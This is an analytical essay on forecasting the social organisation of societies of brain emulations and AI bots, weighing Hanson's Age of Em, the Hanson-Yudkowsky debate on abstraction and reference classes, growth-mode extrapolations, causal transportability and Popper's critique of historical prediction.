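# Forecasting the social structure of societies of emulated minds and bots, and the limits of historical analogy

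## Emulated minds, bots and the question of how they would organise

For about thirty years, a small number of writers have tried to predict how a society would organise itself if most of its workers were software. They have considered two kinds of worker, emulated minds and bots. An emulated mind, or em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. A bot is an artificial agent that does work and deals with others but isn't a copy of any particular human brain. Ems are hypothetical, but some bots already exist, such as today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users.

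If a laboratory scans a contract lawyer's brain and runs a good enough model of it on a computer, the result is an em, which remembers her clients, drafts in her style and loses patience where she would. An AI agent that learned to draft contracts from millions of documents is a bot, however good its drafts. Software that imitates a known person is harder to classify. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, discuss a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. They class the diary model as a simulation because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing their causes. It is therefore also a bot, though it could be mistaken for an em.

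Social structure is the lasting pattern of groups, roles, ownership, rules and ranks in a society. If all the copies of an emulated lawyer pool their savings and are liable for one another's debts, that arrangement is part of the social structure. The bankruptcy of one such group in a given year is a single event, which forecasters of social structure don't try to predict.

### How software workers differ from people

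Most of the forecasts depend on copying. Once somebody has paid to scan a person into an em or to train a bot, a copy costs little more than the hardware it runs on, and it begins with everything the original knew. A copied em needs no upbringing, but the person scanned had one, and an em society that wants fresh minds must still raise some. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects em children to be rare and something like celebrities, since so many later copies will know the details of their lives. For bots, training takes the place of childhood, and one training run serves every copy.

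Whoever controls the hardware can also delete a copy, or save its state and restart it from that point later. This is possible with both kinds of worker, and it permits working arrangements that no human employer could use. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The em sleeps for one full night and is saved. Its employer then runs a copy until it tires, deletes it, and starts another from the rested state, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep. Hanson reckons that ems could also afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their own time, so that an em whose computer was wrecked would survive and lose only a few minutes of memory. But anyone who steals a saved em has the whole worker, and Hanson expects most ems to fear that this could lead to torture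 and slavery.

Ems and bots can both run at different speeds, but researchers have worked out the details mainly for ems, because a brain has a natural pace to compare with. Hanson takes the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. The social consequences come from the speed of light. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an em at a thousand times human speed reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. In that time light can travel 15 kilometres and back, and Hanson thinks such ems could meet in virtual reality without trouble from delays if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. Ems who want to work together therefore have to live close together, and ems at very different speeds can hardly converse.

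Ems and bots differ in how far people can edit them. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared uploading a mind to porting a program. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it, provided she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, an engineer with a good model of synapses and cells could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. Without that understanding, though, the engineer could not redesign the brain, and in his later book Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Developers, by contrast, routinely retrain bots, changing their skills, manners and aims.

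This difference probably matters most for forecasting. An em that nobody can rewrite keeps human habits and wants, so psychology and history may be evidence about it, whereas a bot has whatever dispositions its training gave it. Ems and bots also age differently. Hanson expects em minds to grow inflexible with experience and to retire within a few centuries of their own time. A bot with fixed parameters does not grow inflexible in that way, though a newer model may replace it.

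### The forecasts and their levels

Hanson's 1994 essay began the discussion. It assumed that designing intelligence from scratch might prove harder than modelling small units of the brain, and it concluded that easy copying would lead to a population explosion and falling wages. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether evolutionary competition among such minds might eliminate the things that make life worth living. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that copies willing to accept deletion for the good of their group could act together as a superorganism. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* assumes only one new technology, cheap brain emulation, and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to it. In 2025 and 2026, companies put AI agents to work in teams, which gave researchers a real population of bots to study.

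*The Age of Em* forecasts a society in which employers copy the most productive people they can find, so most wages go to about a thousand "copy clans", each made up of all the ems copied from one original person. (In an MIT IDE interview the same year, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson put it at the best few hundred humans.) Pay falls to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware an em runs on, and the working day is perhaps twelve hours. Yet ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. Most ems are "spurs", copies that do one short task and then end or retire. Hanson thinks they would regard ending less as death than as something they choose not to remember. Employers often copy whole teams together, and clans borrow, bargain and are legally liable as units. Nearly all ems live in a few dense, hot cities. The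 typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Humans quickly lose their jobs but are collectively rich, and live at the margins. The era may last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

That picture mixes claims at three levels: aggregates (wages, growth and population), institutions (firms, families, law and ownership) and culture (values, manners and religion). The aggregate forecasts need the fewest assumptions. Hanson derives his wage level from cheap copying, competitive markets, and enough scanned people and useful tweaks (about a thousand of each) to keep any one worker from holding out for higher pay. His forecast of clans as units of finance and liability also assumes that copies of one person trust each other more than family members or identical twins do now, and that the law lets them act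 on that trust.

The cultural forecasts need still more assumptions. Hanson expects ems to be religious and married more often than people today because he thinks such people are more productive. This assumes that a correlation among living humans would hold in a population selected far more harshly. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex admired Hanson's book but found it odd that it spends two pages on the swear words of the far future.

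Forecasts of the aggregates are uncertain too, as forecasts of culture are, because the two levels affect each other. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages, but he thinks it unlikely because it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. His wage forecast therefore depends on a judgement about institutions.

### The state of brain emulation

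Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping a brain with tens of billions of neurons would still cost trillions of dollars. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers estimate that a complete wiring map of the mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away.

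A wiring map is also not an emulation. Biologists have had the complete wiring of *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm, for decades. Simulations reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but Davy Deng, one of the McGovern researchers, points out that nobody has successfully emulated its brain activity, and concludes that wiring alone does not hold enough information to do so. The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes or how each cell responds.

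The boldest claims concern the fruit fly. In March 2026 Michael Andregg (2026), head of the company Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that a simple neuron model run on the fly's brain wiring could control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Other researchers responded with *The digital sphinx*, a deliberate reduction to absurdity. They attached a worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained the combination by trial and error, and got convincing fly movement. Lifelike behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that the original wiring produced it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed later amateur demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

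Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 give a better idea of what the wiring can do. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons, without training, in a simulated body placed among obstacles and sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. With a control network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, it reached 18 per cent.

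*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) simulated two whole fly nervous systems, one female and one male. The simulated fly extended its proboscis in response to sugar, and its leg resisted being pushed, even when motors replaced the simulated muscles. But it tipped over because it could not coordinate its six legs, and it could not fly stably. Both tasks needed controllers that an engineer had added. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt a published odour-navigation experiment, apparently the one by Minnick and colleagues, and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule that used a single number from the network. If that is right, the gap between 95 and 18 per cent shows that rewiring disrupts one output of the network, and is poor evidence that the wiring itself can navigate. So far the simulated fly has produced reflexes, rhythms and commands, but it is well short of a working animal.

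Human brain research under similar names has a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which the team plans to collect over five years. Even if the project succeeded, the model would not be an em, because it would draw on many brains without copying any one of them.

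Bots, meanwhile, already work in large teams, though Hanson expected ems to come first. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in their field how far it had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities, which at a steady pace implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. The book therefore assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, an assumption that is now out of date.

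Hanson stated openly that his book assumes ems are the first cheap human-level AI. Ems that arrived now would have to compete with bots, which need no brain scan, so his reason for expecting a substantial period of high demand for em labour would no longer hold. Much of his reasoning from cheap copying still applies to bots, because it does not depend on which kind of worker comes first. Applying his reasoning from human psychology to bots would require separate evidence that they behave as people do.

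## When the past is evidence about a new kind of society

Any forecast about a society of ems has to draw on societies of people, because ems have left no record of their own. There are several ways to do this, some much safer than others. Suppose the question is whether ems would form trade unions. Someone reasoning by historical analogy would say that they will, because nineteenth-century factory hands formed unions and ems would also be cheap, crowded together and easy to replace. An abstraction keeps a few features of the factory case and drops the rest, so that one rule (workers bargain harder when they are costly to replace, say) can cover miners, nurses and ems alike. A causal model explains how the outcome comes about. A strike works by withholding labour until the employer gives way. An employer who can quickly start a thousand copies of one willing worker loses nothing by waiting,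 so the strike fails and a union has little to offer its members. The analogy's conclusion is therefore probably wrong, even though ems would share all those features with factory hands.

### Two views of abstraction

Hanson argued about these methods in November 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared a blog with him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly doing this at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. He thought much of the disagreement came from their use of different abstractions.

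In a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson starts from the premise that people make sense of new things with concepts they formed on old ones. An abstraction leaves out some details, and which details it should leave out depends on the purpose. To calculate the energy of a hammer blow, for example, you need the hammer's length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils, but to judge the hammer as a wall ornament, you need its texture and colour. Comparing a hammer to a mask by colour therefore helps somebody decorating a room but not somebody packing a toolkit. So for Hanson no feature is "surface" or "deep" in itself. People fall back on analogy when they have not found the relevant abstraction and have to guess from whichever features usually interest them. He also assumes that economists who study innovation and growth already have abstractions that suit the arrival of machine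 minds. In those terms, he concludes, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly alike, and so they are evidence about the next such event.

Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of abstraction. He wrote that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". A forecaster therefore has to justify the grouping, and Yudkowsky distinguished grouping by similarity from grouping by cause. Someone who has seen people die after drinking hemlock can predict that Socrates will die of it, because he is a person like them. Someone who knows what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle can make the same prediction without having seen such a death. If the next drinker had unusual nerves, the record of past deaths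 would be misleading, but knowing how the poison works would still help with the prediction.

The rest of Yudkowsky's argument is about changes in causes. For decades engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where machines outthink people. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the trend. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, there would be no reason to expect the old rate. Yudkowsky objected much less to extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, when the same sort of engineers would be at work. He concluded that past growth rates are poor evidence about self-improving AI, because it would replace the causes behind them, and that forecasters have to model the causes directly. This approach, which he called the "weak inside view,"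 allows only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. It can support the claim that progress would speed up, but not an estimate of how much.

Hanson objected that this was a false choice, because analogy and causal modelling both rely on abstractions. Yudkowsky returned to the hammer example. Hanson had written that volume and mass determine how much of a burden a tool is to carry in a kit, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and would still be a nuisance, as you notice when you imagine packing it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that we correct abstractions by thinking about causes, though the corrected description (volume, mass and shape) is still an abstraction, as Hanson maintained.

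We still have to decide whose causal thinking to trust, and Yudkowsky partly conceded a weakness in his position here. A causal model can be right in principle without anybody being able to work out its consequences in time. His best example of an event without precedent was the origin of life. Nothing earlier in the universe resembled it, and he argued that only a causal model could have anticipated it. But he also admitted that he probably would not have guessed, from the first self-copying molecule, that birds would follow.

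### The series of growth modes

The most disputed example was Hanson's account of economic history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods in which population or output doubles at a roughly regular interval. On one of his estimates, the interval was about 230,000 years for foragers, 860 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Farming therefore sped growth up about 267 times, and industry about 57 times. If the next transition matched one of these, the new doubling time would be about three weeks (15 years divided by 267) or a little over three months (15 years divided by 57). Both are longer than the one or two weeks people usually quote from Hanson.

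The shorter figure goes back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The first was a sum of exponential curves. Three curves fitted badly, so he used four, but he found the extra curve's doubling time of 58 years hard to interpret. He then assumed that the next speed-up would match one of the earlier ones, counting the step from animal brain growth to human forager growth as the first. That gave a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

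The second model combined three curves with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a controls how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. Larger positive values make the change more sudden, and when a is 1 the formula is ordinary addition. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, which made the industrial transition extremely gradual. On this fit, the observed doubling time of 15 years would eventually fall to a final industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. Starting from 6.3 years, and again repeating past speed-ups, he got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

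The change matters so much because the forecast can depend on the square of industry's doubling time. Suppose H, F and I are the doubling times of foragers, farmers and industry. If the next speed-up repeats the one from foraging to farming, the new doubling time is I × F / H. If it repeats the one from farming to industry, the new doubling time is I² / F, where I is squared because it is both the starting point and part of the ratio. Replacing 15 years with 6.3, and 860 with the 909 years that the CES fit gives for farmers, cuts the second result from more than thirteen weeks to just over two.

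Hanson gave other versions of the forecast before and after that paper. The earliest was a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Another was his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted in full to a discussion list. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, and in a later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*.

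| Version | Industrial doubling time | Next doubling time, as Hanson gave it |
|---|---|---|
| *Long-Run Growth Trends* | 15 years | one month to four years |
| Hanson, sum of four curves | 15 years | 0.05 to 4 years |
| Hanson, CES | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Essay reposted by Finney | about 6 years | 7 to 16 days |
| IEEE Spectrum | 15 years | a week to a month |
| *The Great Cycle Rule* | 15 years | about a month |

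The range in the magazine article doesn't follow from the article's inputs. A doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times give a range of three weeks to three months. A doubling time of about six years would give nine days to five weeks, which is close to the printed range. Hanson may have carried the shorter doubling time over from his earlier work without mentioning it.

The evidence only slightly favours the CES model, which gives the shorter doubling time. Its average error was 1.7 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for the sum of four curves, and both had the same number of free parameters. Hanson preferred the CES model because it did not need the unexplained 58-year curve. He also fitted both models only to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with what happened next. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the sum of curves had forecast a factor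 of 35 and the CES model a factor of 22. But the CES model gave almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, when fitted to the shorter run of data. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of growth rates were more reliable than its estimates of dates.

The CES fit can now be checked against later growth. It put the crossover between the farming and industrial modes in 2020. At the crossover, the formula makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. The world economy grew by between 3 and 4 per cent a year during the 2010s. Growth had not sped up on schedule toward the six-year doubling time on which the forecast of a later doubling time of one or two weeks depends.

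The early data are very sparse. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million people some 750,000 years ago. For most of history, output is inferred from population, since people lived near subsistence. In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a participant who had built a statistical model of long-run growth warned that the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than verbal argument. He added that a curve without a stated model of its errors can fit anything. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* pointed out that even if the growth modes are real, there is hardly any information about the time between transitions. The blog essay *A note on historical economic growth*, however, accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable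 best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, though it grants that there is no strong reason why they should.

Hanson never presented the series as a law. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it failed to continue roughly as before, he put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. That probability seems low, given how much the answer depends on the choice of model. The series does show that growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it is not absurd to forecast another speed-up even though nobody alive has seen one. But the series can't be used to determine whether the economy would then double every two weeks or every year.

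*The Great Cycle Rule* applies the same method to social structure. Hanson estimated that the typical group had about thirty members among foragers, a thousand among farmers and a million under industry. Each figure is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be a trillion. He also noticed that the best-known cycle of each era (ice ages, the rise and fall of empires, the business cycle) lasts between a quarter and a third of that era's doubling time, although his own round numbers for the ice ages give two-fifths. He had no idea why the cycles should fit and called the extrapolations very rough guesses. The group-size forecast is weaker than the growth forecast, because growth theory at least includes mechanisms that could make output grow faster. Without knowing what determines group size, we can't tell whether easy copying would push it towards a trillion or have no effect.

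### Reference class tennis

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in estimating its odds. Forecasters who take the outside view predict from a reference class, while those who take the inside view predict from how the new case itself works. Yudkowsky complained that people who disagree about AI just trade competing reference classes, which he called "reference class tennis".

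Yudkowsky's essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes a disagreement over which past cases to compare with the arrival of transformative AI. A blogger called taw had classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Hanson had classed it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would expect a break with everything before. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. Forecasters can disagree about an em economy in the same way, expecting bondage if they class it with slave societies, or newcomers who slowly gain rights if they class it with mass migrations.

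Yudkowsky did not deny that the outside view sometimes works very well. In one experiment, people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only gave a date, expected on average to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline, so relying on that experience alone would have given them a more accurate forecast.

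Yudkowsky explained why this method suits homework. There are many past cases, they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other, roughly the same forces are at work each time, and nobody had to pick the cases with a conclusion in mind. He compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. Hanson's series has only three or four cases, and it is doubtful that they are similar enough to be treated this way. The growth of animal brains, which Hanson included only as a reference point, isn't a growth of output.

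Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about what data an outside view needs. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that the data must be close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source. Hanson answered that much looser comparisons can be useful. A forecaster could collect past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented, count how many came true, and use that record to judge the next such prediction. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who invents a class after framing the question already has some idea of the answer it will give, and he asked why the class should not be predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the members of Hanson's class, so the forecaster also has to decide which cases count, and will tend to remember the ones that fit.

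That objection applies even when a reference class seems obvious. In the comments on the 2010 essay, Hanson treated past meetings between human societies as the obvious reference class for a future meeting with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead plot how contacts have grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to very peaceful aliens. Both used only historical cases, but they differed over whether to use the average or the trend. Choosing between the two requires some view of why contacts turned violent.

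Hanson's fullest reply is *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). He denied that there was one true analogy and called the past transitions only a "useful if weak" prior, meaning a starting estimate to adjust with other evidence. He argued that dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate has jumped and stayed up only three times. A new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, is therefore unlikely to cause another jump unless there is a particular reason to think it will. He preferred to look for such reasons using abstractions that a substantial research community has found useful on related problems. Economists have tested their concepts of growth on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky's "optimization" and "recursive self-improvement" had no comparable record.

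This is a good reason to start with economics, but a weaker reason to stop there. A concept's record counts for cases like those in which researchers tested it, and every economy they have studied ran on workers who take about twenty years to raise. Hanson was aware of this, and his 2008 article includes a separate argument for fast growth that doesn't use the series. Once machines can do nearly all human tasks, employers can make new workers as fast as they need them, and the slow growth of the human population no longer holds back the economy. This causal argument comes from within the growth literature and would stand even if the dates and doubling times of the past were all wrong. *A note on historical economic growth* also separates the theoretical case for explosive growth from the historical pattern. If better data overturned the pattern of past acceleration, the theoretical case would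 lose some support but would not collapse.

The phrase "outside view" has also broadened in meaning. Forecasters now use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, and even simply distrusting claims that sound strange. Some of these habits are sensible, but the experiments on shopping and essays don't support them, because those experiments tested only predictions from many close precedents. Anyone who cites the outside view for a claim about ems should therefore name the reference class and say how many cases are in it. Yudkowsky's complaint still circulated in August 2025, when the post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* linked to his essay.

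### Conditions for carrying a finding over

Economists, whose tested concepts Hanson recommends, have their own version of Yudkowsky's warning about changed causes. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the use of past statistical patterns to predict the effects of new policies. The best-known case is inflation. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have concluded that it could create jobs by letting prices rise. But workers and firms agree wages with some rate of inflation in mind. Once they see that the government means to keep inflation high, they build it into their wage bargains, and the extra jobs disappear. The old pattern depended on the old policy as well as on people's preferences, so it can break when the policy changes even if the preferences stay the same. Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things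 that the policy doesn't change, such as preferences and technology.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim turned the general problem into mathematics in a series of papers from 2011 on. They call it transportability: when can a researcher take a causal effect measured in one population and apply it to another? Their method is to draw a diagram of what causes what, and to mark every point at which the two populations differ. In their standard example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where the ages of the residents are different. If age distribution is the only relevant difference, the effect in New York is

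P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if doctors give treatment x. On the right, the first term is the Los Angeles trial's result for people of age z, and the second is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. The formula averages the trial's results across age groups, using New York's age distribution as the weights.

The formula is correct only if the diagram is correct. Suppose researchers had recorded language skill instead of age, and the two cities differed in it only because their residents learned languages differently, which had no effect on the illness. Reweighting by language skill would then introduce an error, and the Los Angeles result should be applied to the other city unchanged. Whether a visible difference between two populations calls for a correction therefore depends on its cause. This supports Yudkowsky's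 claim that causal reasoning has to come before the choice of abstraction. It also supports Hanson against any blanket rule that a new kind of society makes old findings worthless, since Pearl and Bareinboim prove that some findings carry over between populations that differ.

To apply a finding about people to a society of ems, a forecaster first has to establish what causes it in people, and then which of those causes would be different for ems. If only the mix of people changes, because employers copy some kinds of person much more than others, reweighting the past data may be enough, provided that the data include people of the favoured kinds. If the mechanism itself has changed, reweighting won't help, and the forecaster needs a new model or evidence from the new society. Where the finding describes something that people chose, such as a working practice, the forecaster has to ask what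 they would choose once their options change.

Hanson forecasts more marriage among ems because married people are more productive. Whether this follows depends on why they are more productive, which the correlation among living people can't establish by itself. If steady, cooperative people are both more likely to marry and better at their jobs, then copying the best workers would produce a population inclined to marry. But if marriage helps because a spouse shares the cooking and childcare, an em in a virtual home with no meals to cook and few children to raise would gain little from it.

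### Rest breaks

Breaks from work are a convenient test because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a worker loses 0.1 per cent of peak performance to fatigue for every minute of work and regains 1 per cent for every minute of rest. To keep performance steady, the worker needs one minute of rest for every ten of work, or about 44 minutes in an eight-hour day. Short, frequent breaks are best, because a worker who rests for one minute after every ten of work never falls more than 1 per cent below peak, compared with 10 per cent for one who rests for ten minutes after every 100.

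Now suppose the worker is an em. Its brain reproduces a human brain and tires at the same rate, so the finding about fatigue carries over. The figure of an eleventh of the day spent on breaks doesn't, because it also depended on rest being the only way to get a fresh worker. An employer who can restart a rested copy, as the surgeon's does, has no need for the breaks, so they disappear even though nothing in the brain has changed. In Lucas's terms, the rate of fatigue is the stable quantity, and the timetable is a choice that people made under the old constraints.

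The causal model also limits this conclusion. The fresh copy remembers nothing of the work since the save, so someone has to brief it. If the briefing takes no time, the employer can restart workers often and lose almost nothing to fatigue. If it takes one minute, it is best to run each copy for about 44 minutes, and the combined loss from fatigue and briefings is a little over 4 per cent. If it takes about four and a half minutes, the loss reaches one eleventh, and ordinary breaks do just as well. Restarts would therefore suit a surgeon with a row of similar operations much better than a lawyer in the third week of a negotiation. A good forecast would have rest breaks disappear from some occupations and survive in others, which no comparison with the human working day would have suggested.

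Even the human rate of fatigue does not apply to bots. A bot may perform worse over a long session, but for different reasons and at a different rate, which someone would have to measure before doing the same arithmetic.

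## Whether the shape of a society can be predicted at all

A causal model is useful to a forecaster only if the future of a society is open to prediction in the first place, and the philosopher Karl Popper denied that it is. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had refuted historicism, his name for any theory that claims to have found the laws of historical development and foretells the next stages from them. A blog essay on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

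1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development to base predictions on.
5. So historicists have set themselves an aim they cannot achieve, and historicism collapses.

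The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended it on the grounds that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. In 1982 Popper also published a longer proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Both arguments concern the content of discoveries, but a forecaster can sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow, or what it will achieve, without knowing that content. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson uses batteries and solar cells as an example. Their cost follows a power law, which means it falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Someone who extends that curve has to estimate future production, but doesn't need to know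 which new material or factory method will lower the cost next.

Step 3 is also too broad, because it follows only for features of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper himself wrote that his argument ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists could still predict "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions".

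*The Age of Em* relies on this exemption. Hanson assumes that somebody has learned to emulate a brain and asks what would follow, so he doesn't have to predict how it will be done. His forecast therefore avoids step 2 for that discovery, but not for later ones. His scenario would produce a great many of these, since researchers would think at a thousand times human speed and could experiment on copies of themselves. A researcher might work out how to redesign an em's motives. Hanson assumes that nobody finds a way to reorganise an em beyond limited tweaks. That is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, of the kind Popper thought impossible, and all the forecasts about em psychology depend on it. The forecast that cheap copying will greatly increase the supply of workers depends on it much less, because few discoveries would make copying expensive again.

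Another weakness of conditional forecasts about ems is that nobody can test them until somebody emulates a brain. Popper approved of conditional predictions because scientists can use them to test theories. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, similarly distinguishes scientific predictions, which help show which models are correct, from prophecies, which only announce what will happen. Forecasts about ems have the form of scientific predictions, but for now economists can only test their parts on existing economies.

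A forecast's conditions can be so loose that no outcome could count against it. An essay on Popper in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx never made unconditional predictions and only pointed to tendencies, which might not prevail. If so, Popper's argument doesn't apply to Marx, but it is also hard to say what would have proved Marx wrong. An em forecaster can avoid this problem by listing the conditions in advance.

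Another reason some people doubt social prediction is that human beings make free choices. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov interviewed Hanson about a draft of the book and objected to details such as some ems running 1,000 times faster than others and having 1,000 times the votes. He wrote that no social science could justify such things, because they are ethical and political questions. In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson took him to mean that nobody can predict outcomes that depend on free, ethical choices, and suspected that he would have complained less about a forecast of greater equality. The objection as Hanson reads it is too strong, because demographers can make a fair estimate of the number of weddings next year even though people choose freely whether to marry. Danaylov himself wrote about justification, however, and forecasting unequal votes doesn't justify them.

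People can also read a forecast and act on it, perhaps by banning what it predicts. According to the summary in Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway*, the economist John Cochrane attributes much of the uncertainty in economics to people knowing the theories and what others may do. He recommends sticking to a few simple principles about what tends to happen when all else is equal. This is roughly the kind of knowledge that Popper's argument still allows.

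### Social weather and social climate

The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, enjoyed *The Age of Em* but agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that its world won't happen. His doubts about prediction are close to Popper's, but he drew mainly on the social theorist Ernest Gellner. In *Plough, Sword and Book*, Gellner argued that scholars can identify the factors that generate the range of options open to a society, "even if specific prediction continues to elude us". Farrell thought social science should aim to find the forces that limit the possible futures. He thought it couldn't predict which of those futures will happen, because the forces interact in unpredictable ways.

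Farrell concluded that Hanson's book, like good science fiction, enlarges our sense of what might happen. He contrasted it with the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, which also describe a civilisation full of emulated minds. In the novels, rulers use the technology to reshape and break those minds, creating a vast hierarchy of exploitation where Hanson expects markets. Farrell suspected that the real future would be strange in roughly the way Rajaniemi's novels are.

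Hanson replied in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* that Farrell had confused two kinds of prediction. Today's winds and air pressures let us predict the weather for a few days, but after some weeks we can predict only the overall distribution of weather for the season. But if the environment changes fundamentally, as when carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, we may be able to predict how that distribution will shift far into the future. Hanson thinks forecasts about ems are like this second kind of prediction, but about social climate. He also asked what use it is to study samples of possible futures without learning something about their distribution. Farrell expected hierarchy over markets, which seemed to Hanson the sort of overall outcome that Farrell had said nobody could know.

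Hanson is right that knowing a range means knowing something about a distribution, because outcomes outside the range must have a probability close to zero. But many distributions fit the same limits. Suppose an em's wage can't stay for long below the cost of its hardware or above the value of its work. Nearly all ems might still earn the minimum, or most might earn five times as much. To choose between these distributions, a forecaster would have to know how strongly employers compete and whether anybody restricts copying. Farrell can consistently accept the limits and doubt that social science can predict the distribution within them. He is less consistent when he expects a future like Rajaniemi's, because that is a judgement about which part of the range is most likely.

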